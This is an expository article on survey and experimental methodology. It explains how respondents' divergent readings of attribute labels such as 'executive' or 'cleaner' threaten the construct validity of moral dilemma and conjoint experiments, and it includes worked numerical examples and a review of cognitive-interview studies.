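# Ambiguous attribute labels and construct validity in moral dilemma experiments

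## What is an attribute label, and what do dilemma experiments infer from it?

In a moral dilemma experiment, people read about a situation where every option harms someone, then say which option they would choose. The situations are nearly always hypothetical. Psychologists, economists and political scientists run these experiments to learn what people value, such as whether they would save the young before the old, or five strangers before one. Researchers have since put the same kind of question to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Researchers cannot observe values directly, so they infer them from patterns of answers. Because the situations are rarely longer than a few lines, those answers depend heavily on how people understand a handful of words.

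An attribute label is the word, phrase or picture used to tell a respondent which version of a person or an outcome is in front of them, such as "executive", "homeless person" or "will die". The designer has an intended reading for each label, which is the meaning it was supposed to convey, but respondents see only the label.

### One choice from design to conclusion

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people who cannot save everyone prioritize the poor over the rich. She first writes a vignette, a short description of a hypothetical situation for respondents to judge. In her vignette, a ferry is sinking and two passengers are waiting for the only place left in the last lifeboat. The one who stays behind will die.

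She then decides which features to vary. A feature that the designer varies is an attribute, and the values it takes are its levels. Her main attribute is wealth, with the levels rich and poor. She also varies the passengers' age, which is 30 or 60 and the same for both passengers in a pair. Each added attribute multiplies the number of possible vignettes. Atzmüller and Steiner (2010) point out in *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research* that there are usually too many for one person to read, so each respondent gets a subset.

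A label is the wording that presents a level to respondents, and researchers have a good deal of freedom in choosing it. For example, "rich" sounds blunt and might invite a socially approved answer, so the researcher writes "executive" for rich and "cleaner" for poor. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) reports an experiment on US presidential candidates that gave each candidate's income as a sum of money, from $32K to $5.1M. For race and ethnicity, the researchers entered "White" and "Caucasian" as separate levels to find out whether the two words drew different responses.

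Researchers can also introduce labels unintentionally. Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016), in *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, asked Austrians what income would be fair for invented employees, and gave the employees common surnames to make them concrete. They realised only after the fieldwork that names such as Weber (weaver) and Schmidt (smith) carry occupational associations, and that they had always paired each name with the same job. They thought the effect was negligible because the associations were unrelated to the jobs in the study.

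In the ferry dilemma, a respondent reads about a 30-year-old executive and a 30-year-old cleaner and gives the place to the cleaner. Other respondents judge other pairs. This is a choice experiment, also called a "conjoint experiment" or "discrete choice experiment", in which people choose between options whose attributes vary at random. The researcher counts the choices, finds that respondents spare the cleaner more often, and concludes that people give priority to the poor. This conclusion, the inferred value, is about rich and poor people, although the researcher counted only choices between two job titles.

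### The average marginal component effect

Researchers usually report the count as an average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability that respondents choose an option (here, that they spare a person) when one attribute changes level. Hainmueller and his co-authors introduced the AMCE, and *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) still lists it among the quantities most commonly estimated in conjoint studies.

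Say that every pair sets a cleaner against an executive, and respondents must pick one. In 100 such choices they spare the cleaner 70 times, so they spare the executive 30 times:

AMCE of "cleaner" relative to "executive" = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40

This does not mean that 40% of respondents favour the cleaner. An AMCE is a difference between two levels, and it means little without knowing the baseline. The 0.70 on its own is a marginal mean, the average probability of choosing an option that has a given level. Some studies focus on marginal means. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 14,239 people compared proposals for regulating AI, reports them in its main text and the AMCEs in a supplement.

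The average also depends on how often each age appears. Suppose respondents spare the cleaner in 80 of 100 choices when both passengers are 30, a difference of 0.60, but in only 60 of 100 when both are 60, a difference of 0.20. If the two ages come up equally often, the average is again 0.40. If the researcher had shown nine older pairs for every younger one, the same attitudes would have produced an average of 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.20, or 0.24. Hainmueller and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and note that the analyst can choose the distribution, for example to match real politicians.

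The choice of opponents has a similar effect. Suppose a coin toss had set each passenger's occupation separately. Half the cleaners would then face another cleaner, and in those pairs a cleaner would survive half the time whatever respondents thought. The cleaners' overall survival rate would fall to 0.60, the executives' would rise to 0.40, and the AMCE would halve to 0.20. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) expected the same halving for five attributes in *The Moral Machine experiment*, a web-based study of whom a driverless car should spare, if they gave equal weight to pairs with the same attribute value on both sides.

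Researchers can do these calculations without a theory of how respondents decide. Hainmueller and colleagues count that as a strength, because the estimate is unbiased whether people maximise utility or follow a rule of thumb, so long as the design assumptions hold. This is useful for learning how the labels affect choices, but it doesn't help a researcher identify the value behind those choices, because the 0.40 would be equally correct whatever respondents took "executive" to mean.

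### Construct validity

Whether the 0.40 measures priority for the poor is a question of construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the concept its user says it captures. The term comes from psychological testing. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They held that construct validity needs investigating whenever no criterion fully defines the quality being measured.

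In their example, a test score correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. But someone who says that the test measures proneness to anxiety is interpreting the score, and has to address rival interpretations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Similarly, in the ferry study, a forecast that the next 100 respondents will spare about 70 cleaners involves no construct, but the claim that "people give priority to the poor" does.

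An investigator defends such a claim by testing further predictions derived from it. If the ferry result reflects priority for the poor, it should still appear when stated incomes replace the job titles, and it should grow as the income gap widens. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of laws that connects constructs to one another and to observations a "nomological network". When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in either of the measures or in the idea of the construct, and the failure alone does not show which.

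Two of their remarks apply closely to dilemma experiments. The first is about a mathematics test on which many students misread the questions, so that a low score no longer implies weak mathematics. The second is about two psychologists who use the word "aggressiveness" differently. One means overt assault, and the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. "Poor" is at least as ambiguous. It could mean a low income this year or lifelong deprivation, and the ferry researcher has to say which she means before anyone can judge her labels.

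Forty years later, Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. On this view, a set of ferry choices can support a claim about reactions to two job titles without supporting one about wealth. Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a measure is too narrow, as when two occupations represent all of wealth and poverty, leaving out pensioners, heirs and the unemployed. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something outside the concept affects the scores, as when a history test requires so much reading that weak readers who know their history do badly.

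He also conceded that people will argue over what counts as irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers' standards describe. Similarly, if respondents think of an executive as well connected, that contaminates a study of income but not a study of social standing, since connections are part of social standing.

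### What randomisation and sample size leave open

In the ferry study, chance decides which job title appears with which other details, so cleaners differ from executives only in the label and whatever respondents associate with it. The difference in survival must therefore come from the change of label. This does not establish that beliefs about wealth caused the difference, however many respondents take part.

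In *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) make the argument with an imaginary research team that sends reminder postcards to people summoned for jury service by a Californian court. A random half of the cards add that those who fail to appear could face a fine or prison. Turnout rises by 10% among people who receive the warning, and the team announces that enforcement messages cause juror turnout. But the warning cards also have longer text, a different tone and a statute number. These features accompany the threat on every warning card, so no comparison within the trial can separate their effects from the threat's. By itself, the trial establishes only that something about the card changed something the court recorded.

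More data would not show what "cleaner" and "executive" brought to mind, because the extra cards would use the same words, with the same mix of associations. In the ferry study, 100 independent choices give a 95% interval for the AMCE of roughly 0.22 to 0.58, and 10,000 choices narrow it to about 0.38 to 0.42. The larger sample only makes the estimated effect of swapping one word for the other more precise.

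One tradition in methodology puts internal validity, the assurance that the treatment caused the difference, first because we learn nothing from a confounded experiment. Esterling and colleagues reject this ranking because they find it unclear how knowing that some cause operated could come before knowing what the cause was. They hold that a general causal claim needs both. They seem right about dilemma experiments, since hardly anyone runs one to learn about the effect of a job title itself.

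Reliability is a different property. Steiner and colleagues use the word for a design's control over measurement, experimental and sampling error, which makes its estimates precise. A reliable measure can consistently measure the wrong thing. Someone who misunderstands "executive" today will probably misunderstand it next month and give the same answer. Messick accordingly described construct-irrelevant variance as "excess reliable variance". High agreement between repeated rounds of the ferry study would not be evidence that it measures attitudes to wealth.

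External validity can be confused with construct validity because both concern going beyond the data. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference*, distinguish them as extrapolation and representation. External validity is about whether a causal relationship holds across other people, settings, treatments and outcomes, while construct validity is about what the particulars of the study represent. Their example is a short course in which nurses at a Montreal hospital gave patients some basic facts and a tour of the building before surgery. External validity concerns whether the course would work in another city, and construct validity concerns whether "patient education" is the right name for it. The name would need changing if the facts helped recovery and the tour did nothing. Similarly, the ferry result could recur in fifty countries and still have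 nothing to do with wealth if "executive" prompted the same unintended thought in all of them.

### Three kinds of divergent reading

A divergent reading is a respondent's understanding of a label that differs from the intended one. It can take three forms, all of which can lead to the same recorded choice.

A respondent may take a label to mean a different kind of person than the researcher intended. Suppose a respondent must give a place to either an executive or a cleaner. She works in telephone sales, where the most junior staff are called "sales executives", so she pictures a young man living on commission. She chooses the cleaner because she thinks cleaning is the harder job. The researcher records her answer as a choice between rich and poor, although the respondent was comparing two people on modest pay.

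Another respondent, choosing between saving an executive and a cleaner, pictures the executive as a highly paid manager, as the researcher intended. But he also imagines the cleaner as a mother of small children, though the vignette mentions neither her sex nor any children. He saves her for the children's sake, and would have saved the executive if the vignette had said the executive had the children. A belief like this, about something the text does not state, is a background belief. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) shows that calling a country "a democracy" also changes where respondents think it is. This violates information equivalence, the assumption that a label changes only the belief it targets. Researchers can ask about background beliefs directly. In *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026),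 for example, respondents guessed a hypothetical candidate's party.

**A rejected stipulation.** A stipulation is a fact in the vignette that respondents are meant to accept. A third respondent understands both job titles as intended and imagines nothing further about the two passengers, but she does not believe that the one left behind will die. She thinks that lifeboats have some slack and that the executive will squeeze in afterwards, so she sends the cleaner first as a courtesy. Her decision about who boards first is then recorded as a choice between lives. This can be hard to distinguish from an added belief, since she invented the slack in the lifeboat. However, her belief contradicts the vignette's explicit statement that someone will die, whereas a belief about the cleaner's children only adds a detail that the vignette left out.

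Dafoe and colleagues set apart experiments that study the wording itself, such as whether people support a programme more when it is called "assistance to the poor" than when it is called "welfare". Such readings are not a problem in these experiments, because whatever the words call to mind is part of the effect under study. Researchers could treat a dilemma experiment the same way, but they could then no longer claim to have measured how people weigh wealth, age or death.

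The inference can also fail when respondents read the labels correctly. Suppose two respondents take "executive" and "cleaner" exactly as the researcher meant them, add no facts, accept that one passenger will die, and save the cleaner. One thinks that a person who has had less has the stronger claim to be rescued, while the other dislikes rich people. The inference to "priority for the poor" is right for the first respondent and wrong for the second. A better label would not have distinguished them, because they agree about everything it conveys and disagree about why it matters.

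All five of these respondents gave the place to the cleaner, so their entries in the data file are identical. To tell the respondents apart, the researcher needs information besides their choices. The simplest remedy Messick proposed was to ask people how they arrived at their answers or have them think aloud as they respond, a practice survey researchers call cognitive interviewing.

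## How often do people read a label differently from its designer?

Researchers cannot tell from choices alone whether people read a label differently from its designer, so they have to ask people what they had in mind. In government surveys and choice experiments about health, the reported shares of divergent readings range from about a tenth to well over half. The range is wide partly because some researchers counted people, others counted answers, and others looked at a single word.

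### How a cognitive interview works

The standard tool for checking how people read a question is the cognitive interview. Presser and colleagues (2004), in *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions*, trace an early version to William Belson, who designed "intensive" interviews in the mid-1960s. An ordinary trial run of a questionnaire is a poor substitute because, as Presser and colleagues point out, respondents can misunderstand a closed question (one with fixed answers) without showing it.

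Interviewers ask respondents to think aloud, saying whatever goes through their minds as they answer, and also ask follow-up questions (probes) about particular points. Broderick, Bjorner and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Between SF-6Dv2 Health States*, used both techniques on a choice experiment about health. The SF-6Dv2 is a questionnaire that describes a person's health on six attributes, including pain, mental health and social life. Health economists ask people to choose between the states it describes, and calculate from the choices how bad each state is. In one of the study's pairs, respondents chose between living for ten years without pain or depression but with constant limits on social activities, and living for one year with mild pain, depressed or very nervous most of the time. Both options ended in death.

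Each of the 40 participants worked through four such pairs on a video call. They read every line aloud, said what they were thinking, mentioned anything that confused them, and chose. After each choice, the interviewer asked prepared questions about how they had decided (scripted probes), then improvised others if something was still unclear (spontaneous probes).

One 50-year-old man, for example, began talking about medication and its side effects, which the vignette did not mention. When the interviewer asked why, he pointed to the words "no pain", because he believed that only narcotics take away the pain of cancer. The vignette did not mention cancer either, and it took a second question for him to explain that people given ten years to live most likely have cancer, or perhaps a neurological disorder.

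The last step is coding, in which researchers sort what people said into categories they can count. Two researchers each coded the same first two transcripts, compared the results and settled their differences. They then divided the other 38 between them at random. One of their categories was "reinterpretation", which covers participants who changed the assumptions behind a health state before choosing.

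Behr and colleagues recommend another form of probing, "category-selection probing", for assessing validity. The interviewer asks why the respondent picked a particular answer, which would suit dilemma experiments well. In the ferry study, asking "Why did you give the place to the cleaner?" might reveal that one respondent had imagined small children.

### What the interviews can miss

Cognitive interviews take a long time (75 minutes each for Broderick and colleagues), so studies usually have only twenty to forty participants. Researchers also tend to recruit purposively, filling quotas for characteristics such as age and education, rather than at random. Such samples can show that a reading exists, but they give poor estimates of how common it is. In Broderick and colleagues' study, 17 of the 40 participants reinterpreted at least one health state. Even if they had been a random sample,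 the 95% interval around that share would run from about 29% to 58%.

The count also depends on the coder's judgement. When someone considering a state with severe pain says she could take painkillers, she may be treating the pain as milder than the vignette stipulates, or she may be accepting the stipulation and describing how people with severe pain live. The coder has to choose between these readings. After the first two transcripts, only one person coded each interview, although the lead researcher reviewed the coding.

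Talking may change the choice. Broderick and colleagues acknowledge this and add that it isn't always clear whether people's comments match what they were thinking. The bias could go either way. A participant who has to explain a choice may invent a reason on the spot, and a coder will then count a belief that played no part in the choice. But people may also read more carefully when someone is listening.

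Probes can also encourage acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests, as Conrad and colleagues (2025) state in the title of their article, *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*. In the cancer example, the interviewer then asked whether the vignette's opening line signaled some bigger health problem. The man had already brought up cancer, so the question did little harm, but a less certain participant might have just said yes.

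All of this could inflate the count of divergent readings. An undercount is at least as likely, because people don't mention what they take for granted. The telephone saleswoman who thinks of an executive as a junior employee on commission has no reason to explain that, since that is what the word means to her.

### Ordinary survey words

Official surveys are the best place to look for reliable rates of misreading, because their designers write down what each term is supposed to cover and researchers can compare that with how respondents read it.

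*Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* (Conrad and Schober, 2005) opens with a telephone interview in which the respondent was asked whether they had done any work for pay in the previous week. The respondent was still getting paid, but school was out. The interviewer had been trained to leave the interpretation to the respondent, so she said "it's your call". She took the reply as a yes, although it should have been a no under the survey's own definition.

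They also report a study by Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad on the tobacco questions in the Current Population Survey, a long-running US government survey. It had three stages:

1. 125 New Yorkers answered the questions by telephone.
2. They filled in a multiple-choice questionnaire about what they had taken the terms to mean.
3. They answered the original questions again, this time with the standard definitions in front of them.

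Over 59% of the time, a respondent's reading differed from the official one on at least one feature. The first question was "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" Some people counted marijuana, pipes or cigars. Others left out cigarettes they had only puffed at or not bought themselves.

Many of these differences did not make the answers wrong. Someone who wrongly believes that hiring a trailer counts as a moving expense will still answer correctly if he hasn't moved. When respondents' readings differed from the official ones, they corrected their answers 45% of the time once they had the definition. Multiplying that rate by the share of readings that differed gives about 27% of answers that rested on a differing reading and later changed. On the question about 100 cigarettes, differing interpretations led 10% of respondents to get the wrong follow-up questions, as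 smokers or as non-smokers.

*When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* (Schober, Suessbrick and Conrad, 2018) reports a similar figure from 131 interviews about tobacco, in which 12% of respondents changed their answer to that question when they received a standard definition. The two sets of interviews may overlap, so the second figure should not count as independent confirmation.

Some of those answers would have changed anyway. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, asked a national sample the same factual questions twice. According to their 2005 review, 11% of answers changed in the second interview when the interviewer explained nothing, and 22% changed when the interviewer was free to clarify. The gap suggests that about one answer in nine had rested on a reading different from the designer's. That share is well below the 27% from the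 smoking study, but the smoking study covered different questions and had no comparison group to show how many answers would have changed without the definitions.

These questions are mostly about facts, but the problem is probably no smaller in dilemma experiments, which are about values. Conrad and Schober say the evidence so far shows at least as much variation in how people interpret the terms in attitude questions. They worry that such questions partly measure respondents' interpretations of the words instead of their attitudes. Designers of dilemma experiments also seldom publish definitions of their labels. If the ferry researcher never wrote down what she meant by "executive", nobody can count how often respondents read the word differently.

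### How much people differ from one another

Researchers can measure how much people's concepts differ from one another's even without a definition to compare them with. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, did this for ten animals and ten US politicians. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each one a target, such as a finch. Participants answered questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" for 36 pairs. Each pair came up twice, and participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

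People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, so they were not answering at random. Two randomly chosen people agreed only 50% of the time on average.

To estimate how many concepts people held for each word, the researchers used a statistical model that groups people with similar answers. The model is weighted towards a small number of groups and adds another only if the answers justify it. For three people, for example, it starts with a probability of one third that all share a concept and one sixth that each has a different one, then updates these probabilities using the answers. With about 100 people per word, the researchers estimated 5 to 13 concepts for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people judged whether a finch is smart and answered similar questions about the other targets, gave comparable numbers.

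The chance that two random people share a concept was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians. These figures are about agreement between respondents, but they also set a limit on how many people can share any one concept, including the designer's. If a fraction *s* of the population has a given concept, two random people will both have it with probability *s*². So *s* cannot be larger than the square root of the overall chance of sharing:

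- at 33%, at most 57% of people can have the same concept
- at 13%, at most 36% can

Marti and colleagues think that they have, if anything, overestimated agreement, because they asked a small number of questions about each word.

As with the smoking questions, a difference in how people understand a word matters only if it affects their answers. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale will still point at the same bird. Marti and colleagues did not test whether the differences they found affect people's answers, so their results do not show that most people misread most labels. Their more directly useful finding is that, across most of the range of actual agreement, participants expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did. If designers are no better at predicting agreement than these participants,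 a designer's feeling that a label is clear is weak evidence that it is.

### Choices about health

Health researchers have used think-aloud interviews to study choice experiments for some years. These experiments are much closer to moral dilemmas than a survey about smoking is, because respondents read two short descriptions, weigh several attributes and give something up whichever option they choose.

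In the study by Broderick and colleagues, 17 participants reinterpreted a health state. Some rejected the stipulation that a bad attribute would last. They reasoned that a person without pain would become less depressed over time, although the vignette fixed the level of depression until death. Others did not believe that two stipulated attributes could occur together, such as severe pain and an unrestricted social life, and chose the state that seemed more coherent.

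Other participants added facts to the health states. Some decided they could live with severe pain because they would take medication for it. A 37-year-old woman considered a state in which she could hardly bathe or dress herself, and said that in her head "I just have a spouse that loves me and helps me". Another participant took every health state to mean a chronic or fatal illness.

Just before making their choices, these participants had completed an interview about the questionnaire, and the researchers confirmed that they interpreted the attributes correctly. The researchers had also excluded very unusual health states by using only ones that had occurred in a survey of 75,000 people, though some participants still found the combinations unlikely. So 17 of the 40 participants changed the scenario even though they understood the terms, and the number might well have been higher without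 these precautions.

Reinterpretation was less common among people with relevant experience. About 35% of participants with a chronic health condition did it, compared with 63% of those without one. Broderick and colleagues suggest that people who have lived with illness can relate to the descriptions more easily and have less need to add to them. Only 11 participants had no chronic condition, so the comparison is weak. If this explanation is right, reinterpretation is probably a problem in dilemma experiments, because hardly any respondent has had to choose whose life to save.

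Sensible respondents can look irrational when they infer facts that the task doesn't state. Economists assume that people prefer more of a good thing to less, a property called monotonicity. They often test for it with a choice in which one option is plainly better, and anyone who picks the other option fails. In *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009) listened to people think aloud as they made such choices and found that inferred information could often explain the failures. Respondents also assumed that more expensive medical tests would be better, and someone who believes that can reasonably pay more for a test that otherwise looks the same. A researcher who saw only the answers might have discarded them as errors, even though the respondents were reasoning well about a slightly different product.

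A Dutch study seems more reassuring at first. For *Exploring how individuals complete the choice tasks in a discrete choice experiment*, Veldwijk, Determann and colleagues (2016) interviewed 70 people who had taken part in one of two earlier choice experiments. Half, mostly mothers, had chosen between vaccines against rotavirus, a stomach infection. The other half were older men who had chosen between screening programmes for prostate cancer. The researchers concluded that most participants seemed to have understood the tasks, the attributes and the levels.

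They had good grounds for that, at least for the numbers. All 35 participants in the vaccine group chose the more effective vaccine when deciding on effectiveness alone, and 94% of them could work out how many of 300,000 vaccinated children would suffer severe side effects at a rate of 1 in 100,000. In the screening group, 89% got a similar calculation right.

The same people did much worse when the interviewer asked what each attribute had meant to them. The questionnaire defined severe side effects as intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Only 37% of the vaccine group gave that definition. About half added effects not mentioned in the questionnaire, such as a high temperature, feeling sick or dying. (The published figure is 54.1%, but the three published shares add up to more than 100%, and 18 of 35 people would be 51%.) The remaining 11% said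 something completely different.

For vaccine effectiveness, 20% repeated the definition and 57% said it meant how well a vaccine works, which is loose but close enough for most purposes. The other 23% understood the term differently. In the prostate group, only 17% could give the definition of an unnecessary treatment. Some men thought a biopsy was a treatment, and at least one believed biopsies cause incontinence.

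The optimistic conclusion is therefore consistent with the poor definitions. People can correctly see that 1 in 100,000 is rarer than 1 in 10,000 and still be wrong about what happens to the one child. They will pass a comprehension check that covers only the numbers.

Veldwijk and colleagues had reasons to expect both better and worse results than in an ordinary survey. Their participants had volunteered for further research, and the researchers suspect that an interviewer's presence made participants more committed. But both experiments used attributes about risk, which people find especially hard. Education seemed to matter too. In the vaccine group, five of the 19 more educated participants gave the exact definition of effectiveness, compared with two of the 16 less educated.

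*A Think Aloud Study* (Whitty, Walker and colleagues, 2014) comes closest to a moral dilemma in subject matter. Its 24 participants, recruited from an Australian university campus, chose which of two health interventions the state should fund. The interventions differed in the patients' average age (from 10 to 85), how many people would benefit, whether a particular need of indigenous people was met, and several other attributes. Participants visibly weighed these attributes against one another, and 22 of the 24 made the same choice when a pair was repeated. The researchers took this as support for the method.

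However, it provides little evidence of how people read the labels. Whitty and colleagues set out to code how people reached their decisions and deliberately left out the content of their reasons. Consistency doesn't show how people read a label either, since they can misread it the same way each time.

One quoted remark suggests what a different coding scheme might have found. A participant comparing two interventions said of one that "it is more expensive", but none of the attributes gave a price. The only one about money was whether the intervention offered good value, and an expensive treatment can be good value. The participant seems to have read poor value as high cost, and a coder looking for trade-offs had no reason to record that.

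### Gaps in vignettes about business ethics

Readers normally add facts to a short text. Beck (2010) reviews the psychology behind this in *On the Usefulness of Pretesting Vignettes in Exploratory Research*, a report for the US Census Bureau. People understand stories using schemas, which are general expectations about how events of a certain kind unfold. In one experiment, participants read about a student called Nancy who worries that she might be pregnant and later has a routine doctor's appointment. Many wrongly remembered the doctor telling her she was pregnant.

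In another experiment, participants read that a man did not want children, that his fiancée did, and that the couple stayed together. They tended to falsely remember sentences that resolved the conflict, for example that she had found out she could not have children. Participants whose story had no such conflict did not do this. These experiments tested memory after reading, so they don't prove that readers had added the facts by the time they finished the text. They suggest that readers may add facts where a text leaves an obvious question open or describes something that doesn't seem to make sense.

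Mudrack and Mason (2013), in *Dilemmas, Conspiracies, and Sophie's Choice*, reviewed the business ethics vignettes that researchers use to study ethical judgement, and argued that many are too vague to ensure that everyone judges the same act. In stories about whistle-blowing, for instance, the wrongdoer may be identified only as a "senior colleague" or an unnamed person who has broken company rules. A respondent who assumes that the wrongdoer is the whistle-blower's boss will think of the risk of dismissal, while one who assumes a peer will not. Mudrack and Mason say that such vignettes allow respondents to "create their own vignette".

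Another story describes a tax adviser who uses deception to reduce a client's tax bill, but it mentions no threat from the client and no reward. Few advisers would risk their licence purely out of kindness, so a respondent may well suppose that the client had threatened to go elsewhere, which would mean the adviser acted under pressure, or that the adviser was getting a share, which would mean he acted dishonestly for his own gain.

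A well-known vignette can vary from study to study. In the Rollfast case, a bicycle company can enter an Asian market if someone makes a large cash payment. Sometimes the decision-maker is the company's president, and sometimes an employee with no stated position, who might fear for his job if he refused. Some versions leave out the size of the bribe. One puts the expected gain at five dollars, probably a misprint for five million. Mudrack and Mason found no explanation for these changes in the studies.

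Mudrack and Mason's review shows where readings of these vignettes could diverge but doesn't estimate how often they do. They examined the texts and did not ask respondents how they had understood them. One vignette, from an earlier study, asked people to judge an accountant who backdated invoices on his supervisor's orders. When Mudrack and Mason had 94 business students rate both men on a scale where 7 meant unethical, the supervisor scored 6.22 and the accountant 3.87. Ratings clearly depend on which man a respondent has in mind, but we can't tell from these ratings how many people in the earlier study were condemning the supervisor.

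### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The table sets out what each study counted and what it divided by.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Result | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conrad and Schober (2005) | Readings of tobacco terms that differed from the official definition on at least one feature | Over 59% | Occasions on which a respondent interpreted a question (125 respondents) |
| Conrad and Schober (2005) | Unreliable answers | 45% | Only the occasions with a differing reading |
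| Schober and colleagues | Changed answers to the question about 100 cigarettes | 12% | Respondents (131 interviews), one question |
| Marti and colleagues | Two people sharing a concept | 14–70% for animals, 13–33% for politicians | Random pairs of people, for each word |
| Broderick and colleagues | Reinterpreting at least one health state | 17 of 40 (43%) | Respondents, over four choices each |
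| Veldwijk and colleagues | Adding unstated side effects | About half of 35 | Respondents, one label |
| Veldwijk and colleagues | Giving a completely different meaning for vaccine effectiveness | 23% of 35 | Respondents, one label |
| Ryan and colleagues | Seemingly irrational choices that inferred information could explain | "Often" | Choices that failed a test of monotonicity |
| Whitty and colleagues | Making the same choice twice | 22 of 24 (92%) | Respondents; readings not coded |
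| Mudrack and Mason | Ambiguities in the text | No rate of misreading | Vignettes, not respondents |

Averaging the percentages would be meaningless. The 43% from Broderick and colleagues is the share of participants (17 of 40) who reinterpreted a state at least once in four choices. The share of all 160 choices in which someone reinterpreted a state could be anywhere from 11%, if each of the 17 did it once, to 43%, if they did it every time.

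The rate per person, meaning the share of respondents with at least one divergent reading, also rises with the number of choices in the questionnaire. If every choice independently carried a 13% chance of a divergent reading, the rate would be 43% after four choices (1 − 0.87⁴) and 75% after ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰). Two studies with equally clear labels could therefore report very different rates.

None of these studies measured how respondents read the labels in a moral dilemma, so they give no rate of misreading for "executive" or "homeless person". The closest evidence comes from the health experiments. Their labels came with more explanation than dilemma labels usually do, yet a large minority of respondents, or about half in the case of side effects, still understood them differently from the designer. A bare job title is unlikely to be understood much better, but designers would have to measure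 the size of the problem for each label.

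## How does a divergent reading distort the inferred value?

How much a divergent reading distorts the inferred value depends on how many respondents hold it and how much it changes their choices. Two small models with invented numbers illustrate this. One covers labels that some respondents take to mean another kind of person, and the other covers labels that prompt extra beliefs.

### When some respondents picture someone else

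A designer wants to know how much priority people give to doctors. She draws a figure with a medical cross on its chest and always pairs it with an ordinary adult, and respondents can save only one of the two. 80% of respondents read the figure as a doctor, as she intended, and spare it 70% of the time. The other 20% read it as a patient and spare it 45% of the time, perhaps because they think a patient has less time to live.

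Share of choices that spare the figure = 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.65

Respondents spare the ordinary adult in the remaining 35% of choices, so the AMCE is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. Among respondents who recognized the figure as a doctor, it is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The designer will report that being a doctor raises the chance of being spared by 30 percentage points, which understates the effect among those respondents by 10 points.

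In general, if a share *p* of respondents hold the intended reading, and the AMCE is *I* among them and *R* among the rest, then

measured AMCE = *p* × *I* + (1 − *p*) × *R*

and the error is (1 − *p*) × (*R* − *I*). Here that is 0.20 × (−0.10 − 0.40), or −0.10. Misreading does no harm if it is rare enough, or if the people who misread the label choose the same way as everyone else.

The error can also enlarge the effect. Suppose the 20% had taken the figure for a paramedic on her way to a crash and had spared her 90% of the time. Their AMCE would be 0.80, and the measured AMCE would rise to 0.48.

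Comparisons between groups are more easily distorted, because the share of people who read the label as intended can differ between groups. Suppose two countries have identical values. In both, the AMCE is 0.40 among people who see a doctor and −0.10 among people who see a patient. The cross is a familiar symbol in the northern country, where 90% see a doctor, and less familiar in the southern one, where 60% do.

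- North: 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.10 × (−0.10) = 0.35
- South: 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × (−0.10) = 0.20

The gap of 0.15 comes entirely from the symbol, but it makes southerners appear to care less about doctors. With 10,000 independent choices from each country, the gap would be about eleven times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance.

The same mechanism can hide a real difference. If 75% of southerners recognised the doctor, and those who did gave doctors more priority than northerners do, with an AMCE of 0.50, the southern result would be 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × (−0.10) = 0.35, the same as the northern figure.

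Knowing how many people misread the label gives only a range for the value among those who read it correctly. Suppose the designer learns from a separate survey that 80% see a doctor, but not how the other 20% choose. The AMCE among that 20% could be anything from −1 to 1, so an overall result of 0.30 is compatible with a value between 0.125 and 0.625 among those who see a doctor. The whole range is positive, so she can be sure that these people favour doctors. In the south, where only 60% see a doctor and the result is 0.20, the range runs from −0.33 to 1, so she can't tell whether they do.

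She would do better to ask every respondent what the figure was and calculate the AMCE separately for each reading. That would give her the 0.40, but only for people who recognised the symbol, who may have more doctors in the family or more experience of hospitals. The 0.40 describes the whole population only if the others would have chosen the same way had they also read the figure as a doctor.

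### When a label brings other beliefs with it

Respondents can also picture the right kind of person and then add to the picture. In the simplest model the additions just sum:

measured effect of a label = effect of the target belief + the sum, over all background beliefs, of (change in the belief × its weight)

Suppose respondents spare a person 15 percentage points less often when the vignette calls that person homeless, and the researcher wants to know how much of this is due to social status. Suppose also that respondents assume a homeless person has ten fewer years left to live, and that each expected year of life makes them one percentage point more likely to spare someone. This assumption then accounts for ten of the 15 points.

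−15 = status + (−10 × 1), so status = −5

Two thirds of the apparent disdain for homeless people was a preference for saving more years of life. The remaining third is sensitive to both numbers used to calculate it, as the table shows.

| Years of life respondents assume are missing | Each year worth 0.5 points | 1 point | 1.5 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −12.5 | −10 | −7.5 | −5 |
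| 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
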